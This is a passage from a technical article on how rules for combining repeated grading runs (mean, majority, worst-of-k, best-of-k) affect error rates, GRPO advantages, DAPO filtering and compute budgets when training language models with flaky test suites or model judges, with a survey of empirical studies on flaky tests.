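| Best-of-3 | 0.0008% | 65.7% | 0.343 |

Worst-of-3 is now clearly better than the majority rule, which would need 11 runs to reach a higher J. J is almost the same for worst-of-3 and worst-of-4, then falls from the fifth run onward, because nearly all the false passes are already gone and each stricter rule adds more false failures.

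Let a be the probability that a correct output passes a single run, and b the probability that an incorrect one does. Under worst-of-k, J equals aᵏ − bᵏ. One more run rejects an additional aᵏ(1 − a) of correct outputs and bᵏ(1 − b) of incorrect ones, so it raises J only while the second quantity is larger. Going from one run to two therefore raises J if b(1 − b) is greater than a(1 − a). For the lenient judge, b(1 − b) is 0.21 and a(1 − a) is 0.0196, so a second run raises J. For the test suite, the values are 0.0196 and 0.0475, so a second run lowers J.

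J weights the two error rates equally, even when incorrect outputs greatly outnumber correct ones. On a hard task where 5% of outputs are correct, 85% of the outputs that pass one run of the lenient judge are wrong. That share falls to 80% under a majority of three and 35% under worst-of-3. The difference matters if the passing outputs are also reused, for example as fine-tuning data.

### The threshold at one half

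Suppose the judge gets worse at noticing mistakes and misses them 60% of the time. A majority of three raises its false-pass rate to 64.8%, and a majority of five raises it to 68.3%. Worst-of-3 lowers it to 21.6%. Majority voting does worse than a single run because each run detects an error only 40% of the time, and at least two detections in three runs are less likely than one detection in a single run. In most cases where at least one of the three runs detects the error, the other two outvote it.

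One half is the threshold in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors vote independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than one juror, and adding jurors while keeping the total odd brings it closer to certainty. If the probability is below one half, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right, and at exactly one half it makes no difference.

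A grader can be right more than half the time overall but less than half the time on incorrect outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a version of the theorem in which competence can depend on the facts. It requires each judge to be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. A grader that passes 98% of correct outputs and rejects 40% of incorrect ones is right 69% of the time on an even mix. Taking the majority of three runs lowers this to 67.5%, and adding many more runs lowers it toward 50%, because the vote would then pass nearly everything.

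The condition for the majority rule to reduce both errors is therefore:

false-pass probability < 0.5 and false-failure probability < 0.5

Worst-of-k lowers false passes on either side of the threshold, since pᵏ is smaller than p for any p between 0 and 1. It therefore suits a grader whose main weakness is missing errors. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, make this argument for model graders of mathematical proofs, where a single check is unlikely to detect a flaw but repeated checks make detection more likely. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, note that another run can add a flagged error but never remove one, so worst-of-k rejects correct proofs more often as k grows.

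Retries are useful when a correct program sometimes fails. A correct but slow program that finishes within the time limit in only 40% of runs passes a majority vote over three runs 35% of the time and best-of-3 78% of the time.

### Why no rule repairs a systematic error

With a systematic error, p is 0 or 1, and every formula above returns p. All four rules therefore give full reward to an incorrect output that always passes and no reward to a correct output that always fails.

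A grader can make both random and systematic errors. Suppose a fifth of incorrect outputs always pass and the rest pass in 12.5% of runs, which averages to the lenient judge's 30% false-pass rate. If false failures are still random at 2%, worst-of-3 gives a J of 0.74 and the majority rule gives 0.76. Worst-of-3 was far ahead when all errors were random. Here it is slightly behind, because most false passes come from outputs that pass every run, which repeated runs can't correct, and it still rejects more correct outputs than the majority rule does.

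Strict acceptance can make a useful grader harmful. Suppose every correct output passes 90% of runs, while one in five incorrect outputs always passes and the rest always fail. With one run, J is 0.7. Under worst-of-k, the false-pass rate stays at 20% as runs are added, but the chance that a correct output is rewarded falls. At 16 runs that chance is 18.5%, so J is negative. In the training model of Rad and colleagues, a negative J makes incorrect outputs more common until they dominate.

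As the number of runs, k, grows, the share of outputs that majority voting judges correctly approaches the share on which a single run is right more than half the time, plus half of any outputs on which a run is right exactly half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the tension behind this limit. The votes may be independent once we fix everything that affects them, including the output being judged, but the voters may be mostly wrong about that output. If we average over many outputs, the voters may be mostly right, but their errors tend to fall on the same outputs.

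Panels of different judges show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority of nine language models was right on 72.0% of items, compared with a predicted rate of about 94% if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. By calculation, nine independent judges, each right 68% of the time, would be right in about 99.9% of unanimous cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Among the most accurate judges, the correlation was 0.56, even though they came from different companies. Reruns of a single judge share one model and one prompt, so their errors probably overlap more than those of a panel.

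### When the runs share a cause

Reruns on the same machine can also go wrong together. In a simple model, all k runs share one verdict with probability ρ and are independent otherwise. The correlation between any two runs is then ρ, and each rule's expected reward is:

ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × (expected reward for independent runs)

Correlation therefore pulls every rule toward the result of a single run. It reduces the benefits of aggregation along with its harms. With ρ = 0.5 and three runs:

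- The test suite's false failures are 2.9% under the majority rule, up from 0.73% with independent runs, and 9.6% under worst-of-3, down from 14.3%.
- The lenient judge's J under worst-of-3 is 0.80 instead of 0.91, and its J under the majority rule is 0.73 instead of 0.78.
- For the judge that misses 60% of errors, worst-of-3 reduces false passes only to 41%, while the majority rule raises them to 62%.

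The mean rule's expected reward stays at p, but its noise falls less with each extra run, in line with the effective number of runs from the previous section. Other patterns of dependence can give different results even with the same average correlation. A fault that only causes failures, such as a network outage, can add false failures but not false passes.

### What early stopping saves

The mean rule needs all k verdicts. The other rules can stop once the remaining runs cannot change the outcome.

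Worst-of-k can stop at the first failure. The first run always takes place, the second takes place only if the first passed, and the third only if both earlier runs passed. The expected number of runs is therefore:

1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − pᵏ)/(1 − p)

Best-of-k can stop at the first pass, so it uses (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/p runs on average. A majority of three always needs two runs and needs a third only if the first two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It therefore uses 2 + 2p(1 − p) runs on average, which is at most 2.5.

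Gottlieb and Hussain propose this "2 + 1" design for reading medical images in clinical trials, where a third reader reviews the images only if the first two disagree. They took it from COSMOS, a NASA operating system for computers in space, which could leave a third computer idle until the first two returned conflicting results.

The table gives the average number of runs for the test suite with 5% false failures and 2% false passes.

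| Rule, k = 3 | Correct output | Incorrect output | Task with 20% correct | Task with 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority | 2.10 | 2.04 | 2.05 | 2.08 |
| Worst-of-3 | 2.85 | 1.02 | 1.39 | 2.49 |
| Best-of-3 | 1.05 | 2.94 | 2.56 | 1.43 |

Worst-of-3 needs few grading runs on hard tasks, where most outputs fail the first run and need no further grading, but it needs more as the model improves. The number of runs needed for a majority vote barely changes. When runs are correlated, the first two verdicts agree more often, so the vote needs slightly fewer runs, but the agreement provides less evidence.

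These savings require doing the runs one after another, which delays the reward. Running all three in parallel is faster, but saves no runs unless the system can cancel those it no longer needs. With a model judge, parallel runs can also share the cost of the prompt. Lail and Markham requested eight completions in a single call and paid about five times the price of one, because the provider charged for the input only once. With a separate call for each verdict, the provider would normally charge for the input every time.

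Early stopping also makes the saved verdicts a biased estimate of p. If an output passes 80% of runs and grading stops at the first failure or after three passes, the average share of passes in the record is 0.68 instead of 0.8. A team estimating flake rates from its training logs has to correct for this or grade a random sample of outputs the full k times.

Whether more runs are worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong reward. *The Calculus of Committee Composition* gives the total cost of a decision as the number of judges times the cost per judge, plus the chance of an error times the cost of that error. For the test suite, with half of its outputs correct, moving from one run to a majority of three adds about 1.07 runs per output and lowers the error rate from 3.5% to 0.42%. This is worthwhile if a wrong reward costs more than about 35 grading runs. Moving from three to five adds about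 1.04 runs per output and lowers the error rate by only another 0.36 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong reward costs more than about 290 runs.

### Rerunning only failures or only passes

Selective reruns take fewer runs than rerunning every output, but they reduce one type of error and increase the other. A system that reruns failures and accepts any later pass is applying best-of-k. With one retry, the test suite's false failures fall from 5% to 0.25%, but its false passes nearly double to 4.0%. Rerunning only the passes and rejecting the output on any failure has the opposite effect, with 9.8% false failures and 0.04% false passes.

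A more cautious policy reruns each failure twice and overturns it only if both reruns pass. This reduces false failures to 0.49% and raises false passes only from 2% to 2.04%. Correct outputs take only 1.1 runs on average if the system stops after a failed rerun. But no policy that reruns only failures can lower the false-pass rate, which a majority of three would reduce to 0.12%.

Retrying failures is safe if incorrect outputs can never pass by chance. This holds, for example, when time limits are the only source of randomness and incorrect outputs always fail some other test. Retrying is unsafe if the output itself behaves inconsistently. If the patch that passes 80% of runs contains a real race condition, best-of-3 accepts it 99.2% of the time, a majority of three accepts it 89.6%, and even worst-of-3 accepts it 51.2%.

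### Voting on each test or on the whole suite

A test suite normally accepts a patch only if every test passes, so it already applies a strict rule across its tests. Even a small flake rate per test can therefore produce a much larger one for the suite. If each of 100 tests independently fails a correct patch 0.1% of the time, the whole suite fails it with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%.

Running the suite three times and taking a majority of the three overall verdicts reduces the chance of a false failure from 9.5% to 3 × 0.095² − 2 × 0.095³, or about 2.5%. Voting on each test first and then requiring all 100 to pass reduces it further. Each test then fails its vote with probability 3 × 0.001² − 2 × 0.001³, or about three in a million, and the suite fails with probability 0.03%. Per-test voting has the lower rate with the same three runs because it fails only if the same test fails at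 least twice, while whole-suite voting fails if any two runs fail, even if a different test caused each failure.

Lyons and Vanderkulk found the same effect in hardware. For a machine with reliability R₀ made of m equally reliable modules, voting on each module gives an overall reliability of:

(3R₀^(2/m) − 2R₀^(3/m))^m

Their example is a computer with only a 37% chance of finishing its task without a failure. Running three complete copies and taking one majority vote would lower that chance to 31%, because such a vote helps only when each copy is more than 50% likely to succeed. Dividing the computer into 60 modules and voting among three copies of each module raises the chance to 95%, assuming that the voting circuits never fail.

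Per-test voting is more lenient, however, which matters for patches with intermittent bugs. It accepts every patch that whole-suite voting accepts, and sometimes more, because if a majority of full-suite runs pass, every test has passed in a majority of runs. Suppose a bug makes ten of the 100 tests each fail in 30% of runs, independently of one another. Most runs of the suite fail, but often on different tests.

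| Method | Correct patch fails | Patch with the intermittent bug passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the suite | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| Majority of 3 suite verdicts | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Majority of 3 for each test | 0.03% | 8.8% |

None of the ten tests fails often enough for the vote to reliably mark it as failed, so per-test voting discards much of the evidence against the patch. The rule is suitable for test suites whose intermittent failures come from the tests or their environment, but it is riskier for code that uses threads.

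Early stopping also saves more test runs when voting is per test. After two full runs of the suite on a correct patch, the overall verdicts disagree 17% of the time, and whole-suite voting then needs a complete third run. Per-test voting reruns only the tests whose results disagreed, on average 0.2 tests out of 100. However, a test that depends on files or settings left by earlier tests can give a different result when run alone.

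The calculation assumes that tests flake independently, which is often untrue. Parry and Kapfhammer (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, with a mean cluster size of 13.5. The main causes were unreliable networks and external dependencies. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) examined 127 issue reports for the SAP HANA database that each linked several tests.

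When test failures are clustered, the suite fails less often than it would if tests failed independently at the same rate. If 100 tests form ten groups of ten that always fail together, a flake rate of 0.1% per test gives a suite failure rate of 1.0%, not 9.5%. Clustering also reduces the advantage of voting on each test over voting on the suite's verdict. If a suite fails 9.5% of the time because one network fault breaks many tests at once, a majority vote over three runs reduces false failures to 2.5% with either method. If the fault lasts through all three runs, the rate stays at 9.5% with both.

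## Theory: how each rule acts on group-relative advantages

Group-relative training compares rewards within a group, so the rule for combining verdicts affects not only error rates but also what training maximises and how noisy each update is. Averaging five verdicts makes updates less noisy if the algorithm only subtracts the group mean. If the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, averaging can make updates noisier, especially on tasks that the model has already solved.

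### Subtracting the group mean

Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the update for a group of G rollouts is a weighted sum of their rewards:

update = r₁u₁ + r₂u₂ + … + r_G u_G

Because the weights u depend on the rollouts but not on their verdicts, averaging the update over possible grading results replaces each reward with its expected value. Bay and Yearick show that including each rollout's own reward in the group mean only multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight. Training then maximises the rule's expected reward from the previous section, averaged over the model's sampled outputs. For an output y, that expected reward is p(y) under the mean and p(y)ᵏ under worst-of-k. Under the majority rule, it is a curve in p(y) that gets steeper as k grows, approaching a step from 0 to 1 at p(y) = 1/2.

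Under the mean rule, the expected update is the same for every k, and the variance due to the grader falls to 1/k of its single-run value. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a closely related result for a model that recommends films, books and music. Several Reddit users had answered each request, and the usual method scores the model's list of titles against one reply chosen at random. Averaging the reward over all replies leaves the expected update unchanged and never increases its variance, provided the scale of the advantages does not depend on the group's rewards.

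The benefit of averaging depends on how much of the variance comes from grading. In Li and colleagues' data, the choice of reply caused 85% of the variance in advantages. For the test suite from the previous section, with 5% false failures, 2% false passes and half of the rollouts correct, grader randomness contributes 0.034 of the total reward variance of 0.250, or 13%. The rest comes from real differences between rollouts, which regrading does not reduce.

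The other rules change the objective. For k = 5, the table shows the calculated rise in expected reward when an output becomes more likely to pass.

| Change in pass probability | Mean | Majority of 5 | Worst-of-5 | Best-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | +0.20 | +0.26 | +0.01 | +0.25 |
| 80% to 100% | +0.20 | +0.06 | +0.67 | below 0.001 |
| 95% to 99% | +0.04 | +0.001 | +0.18 | below 0.001 |

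Worst-of-5 gives an output almost no credit for early progress but a lot for removing its last failures. Majority voting does nearly the opposite, because further improvement hardly changes the reward once an output passes most runs.

### When p(y)ᵏ is the right objective

If the output itself is unreliable, p(y)ᵏ usefully measures the chance that the program works k times in a row. Suppose one patch contains a race condition that crashes it in one run out of five, while another patch always works. The expected rewards differ by 0.2 under the mean rule, by 0.67 under worst-of-5 and by only 0.06 under a majority of five. Training on the majority vote therefore gives the model little incentive to fix the race.

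The same formula gives a bad objective if the fault lies in the grading environment, or harness. Suppose two correct patches take different approaches, and one triggers a test that times out in 20% of runs because the grading machines are overloaded. Worst-of-5 gives that patch an expected reward of 0.33 and the other patch 1, so the model learns to avoid a valid solution. If every correct patch triggers the slow test, the model cannot avoid the penalty. The gap in expected reward between correct and incorrect patches shrinks from 1 to 0.33, and without standard-deviation division the task's expected update shrinks in the same proportion.

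Rerunning the reference solution helps decide between these cases. If it fails the same test about as often as the model's patches do, worst-of-k is probably the wrong rule.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rad and colleagues found that, in a large group, the expected advantages of correct and incorrect rollouts therefore differ by J divided by that standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that random errors can only shrink this gap compared with a perfect grader. By calculation, the fraction of the gap that remains equals the correlation between a rollout's reward and its correctness.

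When half of the rollouts are correct, a single run of the test suite gives 93% of the advantage gap between correct and incorrect rollouts that a perfect grader would give. When 95% are correct, this drops to 69%, because about half of the rollouts that fail are actually correct. Averaging five runs raises the 69% to 90%, and taking the majority verdict of five raises it to 99%.

Averaging therefore still helps in large groups. But training commonly uses groups of about eight, and on a task the model has nearly mastered, all eight rollouts are often correct. Any difference between their rewards then comes from the grader, and so does the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

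### Eight correct rollouts and one flake

Suppose all eight rollouts are correct and each grading run has a 5% chance of a false failure. With one run per rollout, a single false failure gives seven rewards of 1 and one of 0. The standard deviation is then 0.331, so the misgraded rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, as in the earlier table of advantages.

Now suppose the grader runs five times on each rollout and the reward is the mean. One failed run among the 40 gives seven rewards of 1 and one of 0.8. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.0661:

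- flaked rollout: (0.8 − 0.975)/0.0661 = −2.65
- each of the others: (1 − 0.975)/0.0661 = +0.38

The advantages are identical because averaging reduced both the flake and the standard deviation to one fifth of their size. In general, if G − 1 rewards are equal and one is lower by any amount, the low one has an advantage of −√(G − 1) and the others have 1/√(G − 1). The constant in the denominator is too small to prevent this. Li and colleagues use 0.0001, which is about 0.15% of the standard deviation in this example.

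The same result provably holds for averaged rewards. A single vote out of n can have up to n times as much influence on the advantages as it should, so a title named by one person out of 40 can get the same advantage as a title named by all 40. With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is between 0.331 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change one group's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.51.

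In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Rewards of 1 and 0.8 give advantages of +1 and −1, just as 1 and 0 do.

Averaging also makes such groups more common. With one grading run per rollout, a group of eight correct rollouts stays uniform if all eight pass, which has probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. With the mean of five runs per rollout, all 40 runs have to pass, and the probability falls to 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. All eight rollouts could also have the same nonzero number of failures, but this is extremely unlikely. The table gives the share of groups that stop being uniform although their rollouts are all correct or all incorrect.

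| Reward | All correct: not uniform | All incorrect: not uniform | All correct: noise without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 34% | 15% | 17% |
| Mean of 5 | 87% | 55% | 3% |
| Majority of 5 | 0.9% | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| Worst-of-5 | 87% | below 0.001% | 61% |
| Best-of-5 | below 0.001% | 55% | below 0.001% |

The last column gives the average sum of squared advantages in a group, as a percentage of the sum for an evenly split group. With the division, it equals the first column of percentages, because the squared advantages of any mixed group of eight add up to 8. For the mean of five, noise by this measure falls from 17% to 3% without the division but rises from 34% to 87% with it.

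If all but one of the rollouts in a group pass every grading run, the mean rule with division by the group's standard deviation gives the same advantages as worst-of-k. In a group of eight, both rules give the remaining rollout an advantage of −2.65, whether it failed one run or all five. The rules differ on unsolved tasks, where worst-of-5 removes nearly all false passes but the mean keeps them as partial rewards, which are then divided by the standard deviation.

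If all correct outputs are equally likely to flake, the expected update from this noise is zero, because any of the eight could have been the one that failed. The noise still moves the model at random and uses up part of the batch. If one kind of correct output flakes more often, such as slower programs, the model learns to avoid that kind.

Groups that contain both correct and incorrect rollouts are much less vulnerable to flakes. Their standard deviation comes mostly from the real difference in correctness, so dividing by it hardly amplifies a flake. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, and one of the four wrongly fails a grading run. If that is the only run, the rollout's advantage falls from +1.00 to −0.77, so training discourages a correct output. If it is one of five runs, the mean rule still gives the rollout an advantage of +0.68.

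Several studies describe the amplification for other kinds of reward. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves that an error of fixed size distorts the advantages more as the rewards in a group move closer together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in the update, with the variance of the noise in the numerator and the task's reward variance in the denominator. When all eight rollouts are correct, both variances come from the grader, and a calculation shows that extra grading runs reduce them by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

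Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effect an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. Their reward models gave similar images nearly equal scores, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turned the tiny gaps into large advantages. As training continued, scores rose while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. But those changes followed consistent preferences of the reward models, so they show how the division can amplify a systematic error, which repeated grading would not reveal.

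Li and colleagues studied a case closer to averaging grading runs, with mixed results. One run with averaged rewards and per-group division diverged after about 850 steps. On another model, with list length controlled, the same combination trained about as well as 0/1 rewards, so Li and colleagues call their bound a worst case. None of these studies regraded outputs with a flaky test suite.

### The effect on DAPO's filter

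With a perfect grader, DAPO's filter for uniform groups removes tasks that the model has fully solved. A flaky grader gives some of these tasks mixed verdicts, so the filter keeps them.

Suppose the model has mastered half of the tasks it samples, so that all eight rollouts are correct, while on the other tasks each rollout is correct half the time. With the test suite's error rates, solved tasks make up these shares of the filtered batch:

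- One run: 25%.
- Mean of 5: 47%.
- Majority of 5: 0.9%.
- Worst-of-5: 47%.

With the mean or worst-of-5, nearly half of the batch consists of groups whose outputs are all correct and whose rewards differ only because of grading errors. This may look like an improvement in the training log, because fewer groups have uniform rewards and fewer rollouts are needed to fill the batch.

The opposite problem occurs when the grader is so strict that better rollouts still usually fail. Suppose a task's rollouts all have pass probabilities between 20% and 40%. Under worst-of-5, each rollout is rewarded at most about 1% of the time, so nearly every group has uniform rewards and the filter discards it. The mean rule keeps these groups and can give the better rollouts higher rewards.

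A filter for averaged rewards therefore needs a threshold. For example, it could discard a group if its highest and lowest rewards differ by no more than 0.2. With five runs per rollout, this removes a solved group in which no rollout fails more than once. The calculated share of solved groups that stay in the batch falls from 87% to about 17%. The threshold also discards a group in which one patch has a real race but happened to fail only one run.

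### Ways to limit the amplification

The table returns to the example in which one of eight correct rollouts fails one of its five runs. The figures are calculations.

| Treatment of the verdicts | Rollout with one failure | Other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, standard-deviation division | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Mean, no division | −0.175 | +0.025 |
| Mean, standard deviation no lower than 0.331 | −0.53 | +0.08 |
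| Separate advantages for each run, then averaged | −0.53 | +0.08 |
| Mean rounded to 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disputed rollout masked | left out | 0 |

Suppose instead that the failed run exposed a real race condition. The five verdicts are the same, but the patch should now get a negative advantage. Every treatment that weakens the response to a flaky failure also weakens the response to an intermittent bug.

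Dropping the division by the group's standard deviation keeps reward differences at their original size. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues for this when rewards are noisy and close together, and reports better results there. With deterministic 0/1 rewards in mathematics, dropping the division made little difference.

One drawback of removing the division by the standard deviation is that groups with only one or two correct rollouts lose weight relative to evenly split groups. Another is that the balance changes between the reward and the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting version. *Plan-R1* (2025) notes that rewards between 0 and 1 never have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the division at least doubles every advantage. Without the division, a KL penalty tuned for the larger advantages can dominate training. *Plan-R1*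 uses a fixed scaling constant to restore the balance.

*ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides every advantage by the root mean square of all advantages in the batch. This preserves their relative sizes, so a flake worth 0.2 remains one fifth as large as a full failure. But on the smallest model Li and colleagues tested, averaged rewards worked slightly better with per-group division than with batch scaling.

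A floor sets a minimum for the standard deviation. In a group of eight, 0.331 is a natural choice because no mixed group of 0/1 rewards has a smaller value. Small real differences between averaged rewards then lose the extra weight that ordinary division would give them. The floor has no effect on a flake in a single-run group, where the standard deviation is already 0.331. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests adjusting the standard-deviation term for similar reasons, or filtering out tasks whose rewards vary little. Wang and colleagues caution that smaller advantages only slow training toward a reward model's biases and do not remove those biases.

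The system can also average advantages instead of rewards. It treats each grading run of all eight rollouts as one group, calculates the advantages within that group, and then averages each rollout's five advantages. Li and colleagues did this with Reddit replies and improved on the method that used one reply at a time.

For a group of eight correct rollouts, this method reduces the noise from 34% to 7% of the noise in an evenly split group, whereas averaging the rewards first raises it to 87%. A patch that really fails 20% of the time, grouped with seven sound patches, still gets an expected advantage of −0.53. However, the expected update is the same as with one run per rollout, so this method, unlike a majority vote, doesn't reduce the false-pass or false-failure rate.

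When k is odd, rounding the mean to 0 or 1 gives the majority rule. This rule removes nearly all of the noise in solved groups, but it gives the racy patch an expected reward of 0.94, almost as much as a sound patch gets.

The extra detail in a numeric score is worth keeping if it repeats across grading calls. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true/false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10. Scores produced fewer uniform groups in seven of eight settings and better-performing models in 10 of 16 comparisons. Scores also agreed more often across repeated calls in seven of eight settings, so the extra detail was probably not just noise.

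Masking excludes a rollout from training if its verdicts disagree. The rollout must also be excluded from the group mean, because otherwise the other seven rollouts in the group would still get positive advantages. With five runs, masking discards 23% of correct rollouts and 10% of incorrect ones, although generating them may have taken far more compute than grading them.

Masking also hides unreliable code. The patch with the 20% failure rate drops out of training 67% of the time. When it stays in, it has almost always passed all five runs and gets full reward. Training therefore reinforces it less often than a sound patch but almost never penalises it.

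### Dividing a budget between rollouts and regrading

Money spent on regrading could instead pay for more rollouts. The best division depends on two variances and two costs:

- V_b, the variance of p(y) between rollouts.
- V_g, the average grader variance p(y)(1 − p(y)).
- c_r, the cost of generating a rollout.
- c_g, the cost of one grading run.

Under the mean rule with k runs, one rollout's reward has variance V_b + V_g/k, and the rollout costs c_r + k c_g in total. A fixed budget B buys B/(c_r + k c_g) rollouts. Averaging over them gives an update with variance proportional to:

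(V_b + V_g/k) × (c_r + k c_g)/B

Only two terms of the product change with k. One is k V_b c_g, the cost of having fewer rollouts, and the other is V_g c_r/k, the noise that remains after averaging. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

k = √[(V_g × c_r)/(V_b × c_g)]

This derivation is a calculation. Take the test suite with half of the rollouts correct and suppose that one rollout costs as much as 20 grading runs:

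- V_g = 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0336
- V_b = 0.25 × 0.93² = 0.216
- k = √(0.0336 × 20/0.216) = 1.8, so about 2

The gain is small. A budget worth 2,100 grading runs pays for 100 rollouts graded once, 95 graded twice or 84 graded five times. Grading twice lowers the variance of the update by about 2% compared with grading once, and grading five times raises it by 6%. Extra runs are worth more in some other cases:

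| Grader and task | Cost of a rollout, in grading runs | Formula's k | Best whole number | Variance saved compared with one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite, half correct | 20 | 1.8 | 2 | 2% |
| Test suite, half correct | 200 | 5.6 | 6 | 9% |
| Test suite, 95% correct | 20 | 4.7 | 5 | 31% |
| Lenient judge, half correct | 20 | 4.5 | 4 | 28% |
| Lenient judge, half correct | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | none |

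The lenient judge has 2% false failures and 30% false passes, as before. Regrading helps most when rollouts take a lot of compute, the grader is noisy and the rollouts differ little in quality. If a judge takes as much compute to run as the model it grades, another rollout is usually a better use of that compute.

The formula assumes that the scale of the advantages is fixed. With per-group division, following the third row would be a mistake, because averaging five verdicts on a nearly solved task creates mixed groups from grading noise. The formula also applies only to the mean rule and does not account for the lower error rates that a majority vote can achieve. It assumes that rollouts differ in their influence on the model only through their rewards, that costs add up, and that grading runs are independent. If reruns have a correlation of 0.5, the best k in the worked case falls from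 1.8 to 1.2. The variances also change as the model improves, so the best k at the start of training may be wrong later.

On hard tasks, the formula understates the value of extra rollouts because it leaves out the chance that a group contains no correct output. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 rollouts to get 95% of the large-group update on a task solved half the time, but 69 on a task solved 5% of the time. Extra rollouts might produce a correct solution, which regrading eight failures cannot do.

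In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed number of rollouts among questions for this reason. More than 28% of the training questions in MATH, a mathematics dataset, took a small Llama model at least eight rollouts to solve. Their method moves rollouts from questions that have already produced both passes and failures to those that have not. It assumes that a pass means a correct answer, so with a flaky grader, one false pass on an unsolved question could stop the search before the model finds a real solution. Grading that pass a second time would help guard against this and take little compute.

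## Observation: what rerunning tests and coding graders has shown

When the machine and software stay the same, reruns of real coding graders have found far less randomness than in the worked examples so far, where the test suite fails 5% of correct outputs at random. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 archived evaluations of a coding agent's patches, and two runs on the same machine gave different verdicts about 0.07% of the time. Switching to a second machine or rebuilding the container image changed several times as many verdicts as rerunning on the same machine. Studies of ordinary software tests also found that flakiness depends on the setup, and that some tests flake too rarely to show up in a short series of reruns.

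### What repeated test runs find and miss

In a 2021 study, Gruber and colleagues ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 open-source Python projects, each 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in a random order. They found 7,571 tests, or 0.86%, that both passed and failed at least once. Of these, 59% had inconsistent results only when the order changed. Another 28% changed verdict only between batches of runs, which suggests the cause was the machines or the installation rather than the project's code. The other 952 tests both passed and failed in a fixed order within a single batch. The researchers examined 100 of these by hand and attributed 42 to network access and 37 to random numbers.

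A typical test among the 952 must be run 170 times to have a 95% chance of showing both verdicts, which works out to one failure in about 57 runs. Ten runs would reveal about a third of the 952 tests, and finding 80% of them would take at least 110 runs on average. The 170 figure applies to Python projects as they stood in August 2020 and is not a general rule for graders. It is probably too low even for those projects, because a test that fails once in several thousand runs would usually have passed every run and been left out of the estimate.

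Order-dependent tests matter less when a grader always runs the same tests in the same order, but they can cause wrong verdicts when it reruns only part of a suite. Gruber and colleagues found 738 tests that failed every time they ran alone, because they needed another test to run first. If a grader retries only the test that failed, such a test will fail every retry, even on a correct patch.

Kim and colleagues looked for much rarer flakes in Qiskit, a widely used library for programming quantum computers. They ran its test suite 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, which took about 70 years of processor time. Only 62 of 27,026 tests flaked, and their median failure rate was 9 in 10,000. A test with that failure rate would pass 100 runs in a row 91% of the time. Of the 62 tests, 52 flaked in more than one release.

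Rare flaky failures add up when a grader requires every test to pass. The two worst Qiskit releases each had 27 flaky tests. If each test failed independently at the median rate, a correct patch would fail the suite about 2.4% of the time. The true figure could be much higher for some releases, since 13 of the 62 tests failed in more than a tenth of their runs.

The Qiskit study kept the test order fixed and did not deliberately stress the machines, so it could not find flakes that appear only when the order changes or the machines are under stress. It also scheduled 11,000 runs per release and kept the first 10,000 successful ones, to allow for network failures and installation timeouts. Discarding failed runs makes sense for studying the tests, but a training system might record such a failure as a failed patch. The measured rate also depended on how many tests ran in parallel. Qiskit's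 developers pointed out that the researchers' first configuration ran more in parallel than Qiskit normally does, and flakiness fell after the researchers reduced the number.

Tests known to be flaky often stop flaking when rerun on different machines. Leal and colleagues took 137 tests that had flaked in a fixed order in the 2021 Python study and ran each 100 times normally and 100 times under heavy processor and memory load. Only 62 (45.3%) both passed and failed within at least one series, including 49 (35.8%) that did so in the normal runs. Another 61 passed every run they completed.

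Chance alone probably doesn't explain why so many flaky tests didn't flake again. Gruber and colleagues estimate that 100 runs under the original conditions should reveal nearly 80% of such tests. But Leal and colleagues used one workstation instead of a cluster and ran each test alone instead of with its suite. The cause also mattered. Among the tests with a known cause, 13 of 19 that depended on random numbers flaked again, compared with one of six that depended on the network.

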